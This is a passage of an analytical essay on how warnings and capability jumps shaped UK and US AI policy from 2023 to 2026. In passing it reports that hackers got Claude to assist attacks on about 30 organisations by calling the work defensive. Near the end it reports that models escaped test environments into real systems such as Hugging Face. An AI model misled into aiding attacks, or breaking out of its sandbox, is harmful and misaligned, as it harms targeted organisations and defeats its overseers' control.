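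Hogarth's appointment is the strongest link between the warnings and British policy, because it gave a critic of the race to build powerful AI control of a public body. Hogarth, a technology investor, had signed the pause letter and had written that "we are not powerless to slow down this race", as Ritchie and colleagues note. Ministers gave him an initial £100 million and had him report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

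Hogarth's appointment may have resulted from the change of course as well as contributing to it. Sunak had announced the safety summit eleven days before he made Hogarth's role public, so he had already changed direction, and a prime minister who wanted safety research would look for somebody who believed in it. Hogarth also had ordinary qualifications for the post. He had founded a company, run a venture capital fund and co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. His selection is good evidence that ministers had accepted part of the advocates' case, and that advocacy would influence the taskforce from then on, but it is weaker evidence of what had persuaded them.

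No dated proposal for the summit is public, so the argument that warnings of catastrophe drove British policy relies on how the policy's content changed between April and June and on the reasons Sunak gave.

### Brexit, the Lords and an overdue white paper

The most popular rival explanation is that Britain was looking for a role after leaving the EU, and ministers came close to saying so themselves. In the summit announcement, they said that leaving the EU let them act "more quickly and agilely". When a questioner in Washington asked why America should listen to a "mid-sized nation", Sunak answered that Britain was a global leader in AI, according to Verdict (2023). British officials also told the Guardian that they hoped to help coordinate European, Asian and American efforts, and thought their own principles would be more popular abroad than the EU's bans on certain uses of AI.

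But the ambition was already there in March. It appears throughout the white paper, and at that point it led ministers to promise light regulation and a good home for start-ups. The ambition and Sunak's personal interest in technology stayed the same from March to June, so they can't by themselves explain what changed. The ambition does help to explain why concern about severe risks took the form of an international summit, which a middle-sized country could host without having to regulate companies that were mostly based elsewhere.

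Other governments provided some of the opportunity for a British summit. Sunak repeatedly mentioned the G7 leaders' talks at Hiroshima, which could have led to one without any campaign, though not necessarily to one about extreme dangers. In October, ITPro Today reported that the coming summit had exposed different priorities in London and Washington, and that Sunak was concentrating on doomsday scenarios. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead, although critics disliked the short guest list and the gloomy focus.

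There is less evidence that the House of Lords committee's 2018 suggestion of an international conference influenced ministers. Ritchie and colleagues write that the chief executives' proposal echoed the committee's, but the resemblance could be a coincidence, since an international conference is a fairly obvious idea. Ministers didn't mention the committee in the announcement of 7 June. Evidence that an official had gone back to the committee's report in the spring of 2023 would strengthen the case for its influence.

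The slow drafting of the white paper is an often overlooked explanation for Britain's apparent change of course. In 2021 ministers promised to publish it the following year, but Boris Johnson then resigned, and his successor, Liz Truss, lasted 49 days. Much of the text that Sunak's government finally published followed the plan of July 2022. On this explanation, the government published an old policy after circumstances had changed, and there was no real reversal in the spring of 2023.

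This is partly right, since a white paper planned from scratch in March 2023 would probably have treated foundation models as more than one section among many. However, the drafters had revised it enough to discuss large language models at length, and they considered regulating these models and decided against it. The taskforce announcement of 24 April is even harder to explain as an old text. Ministers wrote it after the white paper, about the models that had caused the excitement, and it was still mostly about growth.

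Chloe Smith had replaced Donelan as technology secretary by the time of the Downing Street meeting. Nothing in the official announcements suggests that she brought a different policy, and the published accounts describe Sunak as the central figure.

### Capture by industry or by a fringe

Some critics thought the wrong people had persuaded Sunak. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, emphasised financial ties. Matt Clifford, who advised Sunak on the taskforce and later led preparations for the summit, had co-founded the investment company Entrepreneur First. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, invested in the company in 2017 and again in 2022. Byline Times (2023) focused on effective altruism. It reported that Paul Christiano, who had joined the taskforce, had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and had been a technical adviser to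 Open Philanthropy when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI. His Alignment Research Center was also one of the government's technical partners for the summit.

These connections were real, but their timing makes them poor explanations for the change in policy. Clifford was already advising ministers on 24 April, when the taskforce still focused on national capability and public services. Christiano joined after the government had announced the summit and appointed Hogarth. He may have influenced which tests the taskforce developed, but he can't have caused the decision to focus it on safety.

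It is also hard to see why the companies would have wanted a change, as the industry capture explanation requires. The white paper had already given them most of what they could have lobbied for, including no new law and no new liability for developers. They might have feared stricter rules later and preferred to help write international ones. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both opened London offices that May, also had reasons to be on good terms with the government. Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic praised the summit in the official announcement. But the companies' commercial interests don't easily explain why Sunak left the meeting with a promise of access to their unreleased models.

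The promise turned out to be vague. TIME reports that the government then asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained network, which are a company's most valuable secret. The companies refused, and the government found that its inspections depended on their goodwill. Officials realized they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, dropped the request, and privately admitted it had been a mistake. They did get an assurance that the companies wouldn't keep logs of the tests.

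The suspicion revived in 2025, when Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic, with the money going to a charity he and his wife had set up. In its *Business Appointment Application* (2025), ACOBA, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs, called him the "driving force" behind the summit and acknowledged that some of his policies could be seen as helpful to such a company. It found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in the expectation of getting the job. He had met Anthropic at the 24 May roundtable and perhaps at large events, but never one to one.

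The charge of capture by a fringe is closer to the evidence, except for the word "fringe". People who feared catastrophe did gain influence over a public institution that spring, but by the end of May they included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading laboratories. They also got only some of what they wanted. Signatories of the pause letter had asked for a halt to the largest training runs, while the British government offered research, testing and an international discussion. The programme at Bletchley left plenty of room for subjects other than catastrophe, according to GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together*.

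### How far the reversal went

Britain's domestic policy barely changed after March. Just after the extinction statement appeared, Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, still called the government "keenly light touch", and the summit didn't change that. Shortly before the summit opened, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, described loss of human control as an extreme and very unlikely possibility and himself as "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. He said that developers should not be left to mark their own homework, but that Britain would not rush to regulate. The Institute for Government saw a risk in this combination, since America and the EU might agree on detailed rules and leave Britain with little influence.

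In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, whose teams tested whether models could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks or escape their makers' control. In February 2024 ministers conceded that every country would eventually want binding requirements on the most capable systems, but they introduced none. AI companies' cooperation stayed voluntary. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

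## What moved the White House and Congress

Sunak's change of course is easy to follow because his ministers made an announcement every few weeks. Joe Biden's staff spent much of 2023 on one long executive order, so there are fewer steps to compare. But they talked freely to reporters about what had impressed and frightened the president, which was mostly things he had seen AI do.

### ChatGPT in the Oval Office

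Arati Prabhakar, Biden's chief science adviser, showed him ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. Diamond reported for CNN that June, in *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, that an aide asked the chatbot to summarise a Supreme Court case between New Jersey and Delaware and turn it into a Bruce Springsteen song. Prabhakar later recalled, Quartz reported, that they also had it explain the dispute to a first grader and write a legal brief, and that an image generator made a picture of Biden's dog behind the Oval Office desk. Biden's first reaction was "Wow, I can't believe it could do that." In another profile, *Arati Prabhakar*, she said he immediately asked how it would be used.

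Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, put the demonstration in March, while Diamond put it in early April. Biden had the case in mind because he had just given Springsteen the National Medal of Arts, at a ceremony on 21 March, so the demonstration can't have come before the week of the pause letter's printed date. Early April seems more likely, because Diamond was writing within three months of the event and placed the ceremony "weeks earlier". By then the pause letter had been in the news for about a week, and the extinction statement was about eight weeks away.

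The extinction statement therefore did not put AI on Biden's agenda. The pause letter is harder to rule out, but Diamond wrote that by the time of the meeting it had been clear in the West Wing "for weeks" that AI should be a top priority. That would date the decision to about mid-March, just after GPT-4 came out and before the letter reached the press. But Diamond's article is a little imprecise about the order of events, since the same passage describes industry leaders warning of "the risk of extinction from AI", a phrase from the statement of 30 May.

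Levy wrote that it all happened "because ChatGPT had stunned the world". People who had advised the White House told Diamond something similar. After the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights came out in October 2022, they had worried that the administration was paying too little attention to AI, but now they saw it becoming more active. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Blueprint, said that ChatGPT had managed to "democratize the fear" that specialists already felt. His remark credits ChatGPT, but it is also consistent with ChatGPT having influenced policy indirectly, through the warnings.

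### Cloned voices, a dog and a film

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led work on the order, gave the best-known description of the president's state of mind. He told Boak and O'Brien (2023), for the Associated Press report *Biden signing new AI order*, that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Reed's examples were fake images of Biden and his dog, bad poetry, and software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien report that the fakes led Biden to make labels and watermarks for AI-generated material a priority, and that he wanted to protect older people from scammers who used cloned voices to pose as relatives on the phone.

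Reed had been alarmed for some time. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile from the week of the order, describes his meeting that spring with Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology. They told him that new AI tools would soon be able to instantly exploit holes in computer code and imitate people's voices. They said society had lost its "first battle with AI" over social media. Reed said the meeting strengthened his belief that AI would make it hard to tell what was real.

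This was organised advocacy, and Harris had signed the pause letter. But the arguments Reed passed on were about deception and hacking. Reed had also helped to set up Harris's organisation in 2018 and had spent years criticising social media companies, so his visitors were lobbying someone who was already sympathetic. When he listed his technology priorities on a card for a new colleague early in Biden's term, he already included AI, though he ranked it last.

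*Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* may have sharpened Biden's interest in AI, but it didn't start the work on his executive order. Biden watched the film, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine and kills its crew, during a weekend at Camp David. If the president hadn't already been worried, Reed said, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The headline of the Fortune article *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order* (Hagy and Jones, 2023) refers to the film, but the article notes that the film opened on 12 July and that the order was months in the making. Diamond had reported in June that officials were already preparing executive orders.

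| Influence | Main subject | Category |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT demonstration | What a chatbot could do and how people would use it | Capability |
| Fake images and cloned voices | Deception and scams | Capability |
| Reed's meeting with Harris | Voice cloning, hacking, lessons from social media | Neither: advocacy about misuse |
| *Mission: Impossible* | A machine that escapes control and kills | Neither: fiction, though close to the extinction-risk argument |
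| Regret over social media | Washington's earlier failure to regulate | Neither |

None of the five fits the extinction-risk argument. Reed came closest to it in his interviews when he discussed whether to work on existing harms, such as biased hiring software, or on possible future ones, a question that divided Washington. "My job is to lose sleep over both," he said, and he thought Biden agreed with both sides.

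### Why the stories prove little

Reed told the story of the dog and the film to the Associated Press as the White House was presenting the order to the public. A deputy chief of staff in that position picks examples that voters will understand, and a grandmother who loses her savings to a cloned voice is easier to explain than a model that deceives its testers. He also had reason to stress everyday harms because labour and civil-rights groups, whose support the Democrats needed, had been pressing the White House not to neglect those harms. Even if the extinction-risk argument had influenced the order, Reed would have been very unlikely to mention it in these interviews.

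Prabhakar's accounts have a different weakness. They come from 2024 profiles about her importance, one of which suggested that the order might not have happened without her. The profiles may be right, but people tend to embellish good anecdotes as they retell them, and two careful reporters already disagree about the month in which this one took place.

Even an honest witness could report only what had impressed him. Reed could remember being alarmed by voice cloning, but he had no way to know whether the same order would have emerged if nobody had shown him the technology. The stories are also nearly all about two men at the top. A president's alarm can explain why his staff met two or three times a week and why he told them not to work at "a normal government pace". It explains much less about who chose a particular clause, and some of the people who could have done so, such as the RAND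 researchers who sent in drafts, don't appear in these stories.

Diamond's report deserves more weight than the other accounts because he wrote it four months before Biden signed the executive order, when nobody knew which parts of the work would need defending. It suggests that ChatGPT was the reason for the urgency. The order itself is better evidence of what shaped its content.

### Two provisions and their baseline

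The Blueprint is a useful baseline because Biden's own White House wrote it, a year before the order and without any concern about extinction. The non-binding, 73-page document has five principles, which The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* lists as safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. It predates ChatGPT by nearly two months, so a difference between it and the order could come from the shock of ChatGPT, the warnings or both, and only the nature of the difference can help to decide which.

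| | Blueprint, October 2022 | Executive order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in housing | Tenant-screening software named among the systems it covers | Housing department to issue guidance on such software within 180 days |
| Testing of AI systems | Tests before release, with results public where possible | Developers of the largest models to report test results to the government |
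| Computation used in training | No threshold | Reporting above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |

Neither ChatGPT nor warnings of catastrophe are needed to explain the content of the housing provision. Landlords had been using software to screen tenants for years, and the Blueprint had already named the problem. Biden also signed an order against algorithmic discrimination in federal agencies early in 2023. ChatGPT may have helped turn a recommendation into an instruction with a deadline by prompting a large order that could include the provision. Advocates also worked to keep it there. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, said in late summer that she and her allies were trying to keep the White House focused on bias, and afterwards she was "thrilled" with the result.

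The reporting rule has no real counterpart in the Blueprint. The Blueprint already called for developers to test their systems before release, but the rule added a duty that depended on the size of the training run, whatever the model was for. Companies had to tell the government about their training, their security and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was several times higher than outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4, so Biden was asking for reports on models that, as far as anyone knew, did not exist yet.

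An official reacting to ChatGPT would be unlikely to have started with the reporting rule, because the models that produced fake voices, homework and false statements were all well below its threshold. Such an official might well have ordered labels for synthetic images, which Biden also did. The reporting rule makes more sense if the officials who wrote it expected the next generation of models to be dangerous in a way the current one was not.

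### Whether national security would have been enough

That person need not have feared that machines would escape control and cause extinction. National-security officials were already treating computing power as a strategic resource before ChatGPT, when they restricted chip sales to China, and a government that restricts a rival's large training runs has an obvious interest in knowing about those of its own companies. The officials also worried about Russian and Chinese military uses of AI, and about terrorists getting the technology.

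Concern about biosecurity explains even more. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological data was a thousand times lower than the general one. That makes more sense as a response to fear of engineered viruses than to fear of losing control of AI, since a model that knows about little besides proteins is unlikely to take over. Biological threats were already a concern at the top of government by the summer, when cabinet members tried ChatGPT and one asked it for help with a bioweapon, which it refused or failed to give.

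But biosecurity was also partly the advocates' cause. In July 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had signed the extinction statement two months earlier, told senators that within two to three years AI might supply the missing steps for large-scale biological attacks. He said that officials his company had briefed found its results "disquieting". Officials who took his warning seriously would have been responding to catastrophic-risk advocacy, whether or not they accepted the extinction-risk argument.

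Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, because Congress had given him no power to regulate AI models. His lawyers would have had to describe the danger as a matter of national security whatever had persuaded their colleagues. Language about defence is therefore roughly as likely under either explanation, so it does little to show which is right.

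The fear of losing control of AI shows most clearly in how the order defined the models it was concerned with. It described them as models that could pose serious risks, and gave three examples: making it easier to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The first two are standard concerns for a defence ministry. The third uses the vocabulary of AI safety research, and nothing like it appears in the Blueprint.

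Without the phrase, the same companies would still have had to report the same training runs, because the interim threshold was based on the number of computing operations. The loss-of-control argument probably helped to shape the text, but biosecurity and ordinary national-security concerns could have produced most of the reporting duty without it. The Blueprint doesn't show whether they would have, because it is about the public's rights. The reporting rule might look less new if the National Security Council had written a companion volume in October 2022.

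### The Senate hearings

The White House acted partly because it expected little from Congress. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order* describes how the failure of a federal privacy bill in 2022 strengthened the view that legislators could not keep up with technology.

They certainly held meetings about it. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach listed the 21 witnesses by background and sorted statements from 15 hours of testimony into themes. Three accounts of AI prevailed, and in her telling industry witnesses introduced them and senators took them up:

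- AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but couldn't yet, and at the next hearing Senator Blumenthal listed curing cancer among its productive uses.
- AI is inevitable. An executive from the chipmaker Nvidia said the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image.
- American companies must lead, so that AI reflects American values and not those of the Chinese Communist Party.

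Leach writes that the witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, but her table places eight of the 21 solely in the industry, and five more have mixed or former ties to it. One of those five is Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both open letters and used his appearance to ask for licences and for research on defences against rogue AI. Counting him as an industry voice makes the category too broad to explain what witnesses said. Leach's text also counts "ten of sixteen" participants as industry, which doesn't match the table.

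Extinction is not among Leach's three themes, although it came up often. Senators and witnesses discussed it at length at the July 2023 hearing with Amodei, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Blumenthal took the possibility seriously in his opening remarks. Leach was looking for shared assumptions that served the industry, and a reader with a different question could have identified extinction as a fourth theme in the same transcripts. However, one of the other hearings was about journalism and another was about election deepfakes, which suggests some balance. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security.

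Her second theme helps to explain how senators responded to the warnings. Blumenthal believed that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. But he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. He accepted much of what the campaigners said about the danger but rejected a pause, their main proposal, as unrealistic, which left him with licences, testing and a new agency.

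### The "doomsday" forum

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, ran a separate series of nine closed forums in the autumn of 2023, with more than 150 experts. Only one, on 6 December, dealt mainly with catastrophe. There, senators heard from Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI and Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

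The guests disagreed about how large the danger was, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Some were convinced that artificial general intelligence threatened humanity, and others doubted that anyone would build it soon. Schumer found the panel calmer than the public debate. Todd Young, one of the Republicans who helped him, said there were "many gradations" between doomsday and no doomsday, and wanted a way to measure them. At a second forum later that day, on defence, the guests largely agreed that America must spend enough to keep up with China.

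The forum can't have influenced Biden's order, which came five weeks earlier. It is better evidence of access than of influence. It probably had a modest effect on the senators' roadmap of May 2024. Wasil and Durgin quote the senators as wanting a policy framework based on analysis of how likely artificial general intelligence was and how great its risks would be. The roadmap's largest concrete proposal was at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence, and it contained no draft law.

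### What the bills were about

*Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) counts at least 150 AI bills introduced in Congress in 2023 and 2024, twice as many as in the previous two years. None became law, though an annual defence act included some AI provisions. Six had passed in the previous Congress, when there was almost no public excitement about AI.

No available dataset gives the share of bills that addressed catastrophic risk. Three come near enough to be useful.

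| Dataset | What it covers | Most common subjects | Treatment of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carvão and colleagues | 150 bills, 2023–2024 | Responsible and ethical AI (71), national security (24) | No separate category |
| AGORA, at Georgetown University | 147 enacted laws and provisions, 2020 to March 2025 | Security, reliability, safety | No separate category in the published analysis |
| MIT's classification of AGORA | About 1,000 documents, mostly American | Security flaws, failures of governance, unreliable systems, privacy, transparency | Related categories, in neither the top nor the bottom five |

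Carvão and colleagues used software to assign each bill a main theme. Almost half came under responsible and ethical AI, a label broad enough to cover both a bill on biased hiring and one on dangerous models, so the figure can't show how often catastrophe came up. The same is true of the 16 per cent labelled national security. Individual bills show the subject matter more clearly. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) mentions proposals on AI in campaign advertising, employers' use of AI to monitor staff, and copies of people's voices and faces. All three address harms that a legislator could have read about in the news.

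Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* draws on AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies that Georgetown's CSET maintains. It covers only measures that Congress enacted, most of them parts of annual defence acts. The measures mainly commission studies, support research or bring people together, and very few place requirements on AI systems. Those classed as "safety" include a review of ways to protect against biological attacks that use AI and rules on drones that lose their satellite signal. The enacted measures are a fair record of what members agreed on but a poor sample of what they wanted, because defence acts pass every year and most other bills don't.

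The MIT AI Risk Initiative had a language model score the archive's documents on their coverage of 24 types of risk, including AI that pursues goals of its own. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) explains that a document needs several sentences on a type of risk to score well on it. The highest-scoring subjects are familiar to anyone who regulates software. The researchers warn that the model tends to credit documents with covering a risk when they contain only general language about governance, so the ranking is a rough guide.

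Interviews suggest that fear reached Congress and then subsided. A former official who now handles regulation for a company told Carvão and colleagues that several senators had wanted to regulate algorithms themselves around the start of 2023 because of "the fear and the hype", which had since calmed down. Congressional staff said that bills rarely pass against the wishes of major companies, whose lobbyists had multiplied since ChatGPT. One staffer said that Congress is most comfortable reacting to "a rupture or big problem". ChatGPT had amazed members and the warnings had worried some of them, but by the end of 2024 nothing had happened that felt to Congress like a rupture.

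## Whether later capability jumps led to the same policies

Several jumps in AI capability over the next two years could have been the kind of rupture the congressional staffer had in mind, and they provide a rough test of the explanations for 2023. If a visible jump is enough to produce safety policy, later jumps should have produced it too. If the response depends on who interprets the jump, governments should sometimes have tightened their rules and sometimes loosened them.

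| Period | Jump | Warnings | Policy result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | DeepSeek's R1, a cheap Chinese model close to the best American ones | An international report by 100 experts | Repeal of Biden's order; Britain and the United States refuse to sign in Paris and drop "safety" from their institutes' names |
| April–July 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software | Anthropic's own, and letters from politicians | Voluntary testing before release; brief export controls on two models |
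| September–December 2026 | None as sudden, but AI agents had broken into real systems that summer | Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic | A voluntary accord and several bills, but no federal law |

### DeepSeek and the turn to competition

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. Anyone could download it. DeepSeek had said the final training run for the underlying model cost less than $6 million. A week later, DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

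R1 was a smaller advance in capability than the reaction suggests, because OpenAI had offered a comparable model, o1, since the previous autumn. The surprise was that a Chinese company had caught up so cheaply, despite American limits on chip sales. DeepSeek therefore raised AI's commercial profile more than it changed anyone's view of what machines could do, and politicians, unsurprisingly, mostly saw a race.

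The release of R1 didn't cause the best-known AI policy change of January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's AI order the same day, which was his first day back in office, and his party had promised the repeal in its platform six months earlier. Three days later he signed a new order that effectively ended the testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. By 24 January, three days before Nvidia's shares fell, Frazier, Gavoor and Patja (2025), in *Aram Gavoor on the Trump Administration's AI Pivot*, were already discussing the change as a swap of safeguards for Stargate, a huge data-centre project.

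The change of president explains the repeal better than DeepSeek does, but it explains only part of the retreat, which began under Biden. The AI Now Institute points to an October 2024 speech in which Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the government as a supporter of the leading AI companies against China. That summer, California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which would have required documentation and reviews for the largest models. OpenAI lobbied against the bill fifteen months after Sam Altman had told the Senate that regulation was essential. Eight Democratic members of Congress also opposed it, to protect the state's "innovation economy", and the Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it.

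The warnings continued. In late January 2025, 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, with advisers from 30 countries, published a long report on AI safety that covered loss of control. It had far more official backing than either open letter of 2023. Less than two weeks later, at the Paris summit, part of the series begun at Bletchley, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.

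Britain's reasons differed from America's. According to the AI Now Institute, Trump's officials treated foreign regulation as an attack on American companies. British ministers complained that the text was vague about global governance and weak on national security. Days later, they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Americans renamed theirs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* describes the British change as a sharp turn that brought Britain into line with Washington.

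Britain had also changed its government, but that should have led to more regulation. Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. They had also published a plan for growth through AI a week before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 can't have prompted the plan. The change of government in Washington therefore seems to explain more of Britain's policy than the change in London does.

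The institutes' work changed less than their new names suggest. Rachovitsa writes that the British institute removed phrases such as "societal impacts" from its public material, and that American officials told scientists working with CAISI to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills they listed. Testing of models for dangerous abilities continued. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised to remove regulations, but AGORA's summary, *2025 AI Action Plan*, also lists evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity among the plan's priorities. Work on bias and fairness, which critics of the extinction-risk argument had wanted governments to put first, fared worse under Trump than tests for weapons. This is only slight evidence that the campaigners of 2023 had a lasting effect, since national security could again explain the tests.

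Italy did almost exactly what it had done in 2023. Ten days after R1's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, again on privacy grounds.

### Mythos and the danger to banks

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation that would have left American AI companies largely free of regulation. GZERO Media reports that on 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected customers because it could find weaknesses in software. The same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the model.

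Unlike ChatGPT, Mythos was not available to the public. Bessent didn't need voters to be alarmed, because he was responsible for the banks that the model might help to attack. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* reports that he was already concerned about the payment system before models such as Mythos added to the pressure.

Both the capability and the warning came from Anthropic, so their effects are hard to separate. But this warning was probably easier to act on than the extinction statement, because a bank can check whether a model finds security flaws in its software, whereas an official can't check a claim that some future model will end humanity.

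Earlier attacks had prompted less government action than Mythos did. Chinese hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations by telling it that the work was defensive and for legitimate companies. IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* describes the hearing that followed, at which one congressman said "we're screwed" if the country got this wrong. The White House still published its hands-off framework in March. Mythos had not yet caused such harm, but the prospect of much greater harm led the Treasury to call in bankers within a day.

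Congress responded to Mythos with a mix of fears. Newsday reported that at a House roundtable soon after the announcement, members brought up pornographic fakes, energy use and the war with Iran as well as the new model. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank ITIF, didn't think AI would kill anyone in the room but wanted the government to pay for safety research.

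The formal requests were narrower. In May, 35 House members from both parties, led by the Republican Bob Latta, wrote to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. MLex's *US House lawmakers urge 'federal-industry' response to AI-charged cyber threats* (2026) reports that the members wanted wider access to such models for defenders. They also asked for help handling the expected flood of newly found flaws and for faster repairs to critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* (2026). These requests address hacking. Someone who mainly feared loss of control would have asked for something else, and might have objected to wider access.

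### How Trump's order shrank

By May some officials were comparing their plans for AI to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines before sale. Platformer reported that the White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. Steve Bannon and more than 60 others on Trump's side of politics asked him to make testing mandatory. The administration had rejected nearly all regulation in March, so this was a large change in what people were willing to discuss.

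Officials drafted an order much weaker than the talk had suggested. Companies could voluntarily have given the government access to a new model for up to 90 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that his former AI adviser, David Sacks, had phoned him that morning. Sacks purportedly passed on the fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had also spoken to the president. Trump said he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China.

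One person familiar with the discussions called the order "just something doomers wanted", according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the remark to Sacks, but Axios did not name its source. Sacks certainly held that kind of view. In November 2025 he drew on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research to blame public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). So by 2026 an association with the campaigners could count against a proposal at the White House, whereas in 2023 Rishi Sunak had cited their warnings to justify his summit.

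Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, eight weeks after Mythos was announced. The main change was to cut the 90 days to 30. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the head of the National Security Agency decide which models need attention, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. It rules out any mandatory licence and directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.

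Unlike Biden's order, Trump's is almost entirely about hacking. It closely follows the demonstrated danger, as we would expect if the shock was enough. Some of it also fits the window view, since the companies already had testing agreements with CAISI, and Frazier and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had earlier proposed a similar review period.

A change of government can't explain this episode, because the same president was in office in March and in June. The new capability explains why there was an order, but not why it was voluntary or why 90 days became 30. The telephone calls are the best evidence on those two points. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule* similarly says that a dramatic shift seemed likely after Mythos but did not happen.

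About ten days later, the government took its strongest action, without using the new order. It imposed export controls on two more Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 13 June, in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, that the company responded by switching both off for all customers. By 1 July the White House had cleared them after reviewing their hacking abilities (Ticong, 2026, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*).

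No government had done anything so drastic to a leading model in 2023, except perhaps Italy, which had also relied on an existing legal power. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that, without a settled procedure, the White House would improvise its response to an emergency. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, saw the directive as a sign of the same lack of procedure.

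The voluntary scheme seems to have become less voluntary. In October officials still hadn't published its details, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, called it a licensing system in practice. If he is right, the opponents of the May draft correctly predicted this outcome but failed to prevent it.

### What was under way before Coxon resigned

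In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. One target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and gave up his shares. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards "self-improving superintelligence" and gambling with people's lives. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

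It would be easy to credit him with everything that followed, so the dates matter.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Under way before 8 September? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | House bill to require a "kill switch" for advanced AI | Yes |
| August | White House shares its voluntary testing framework with companies | Yes, under the June order |
| Early September | California laws on auditors and independent assessors | Yes, the legislature had been working on one since 2025 |
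| 9 September | Bernie Sanders announces a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Unknown |
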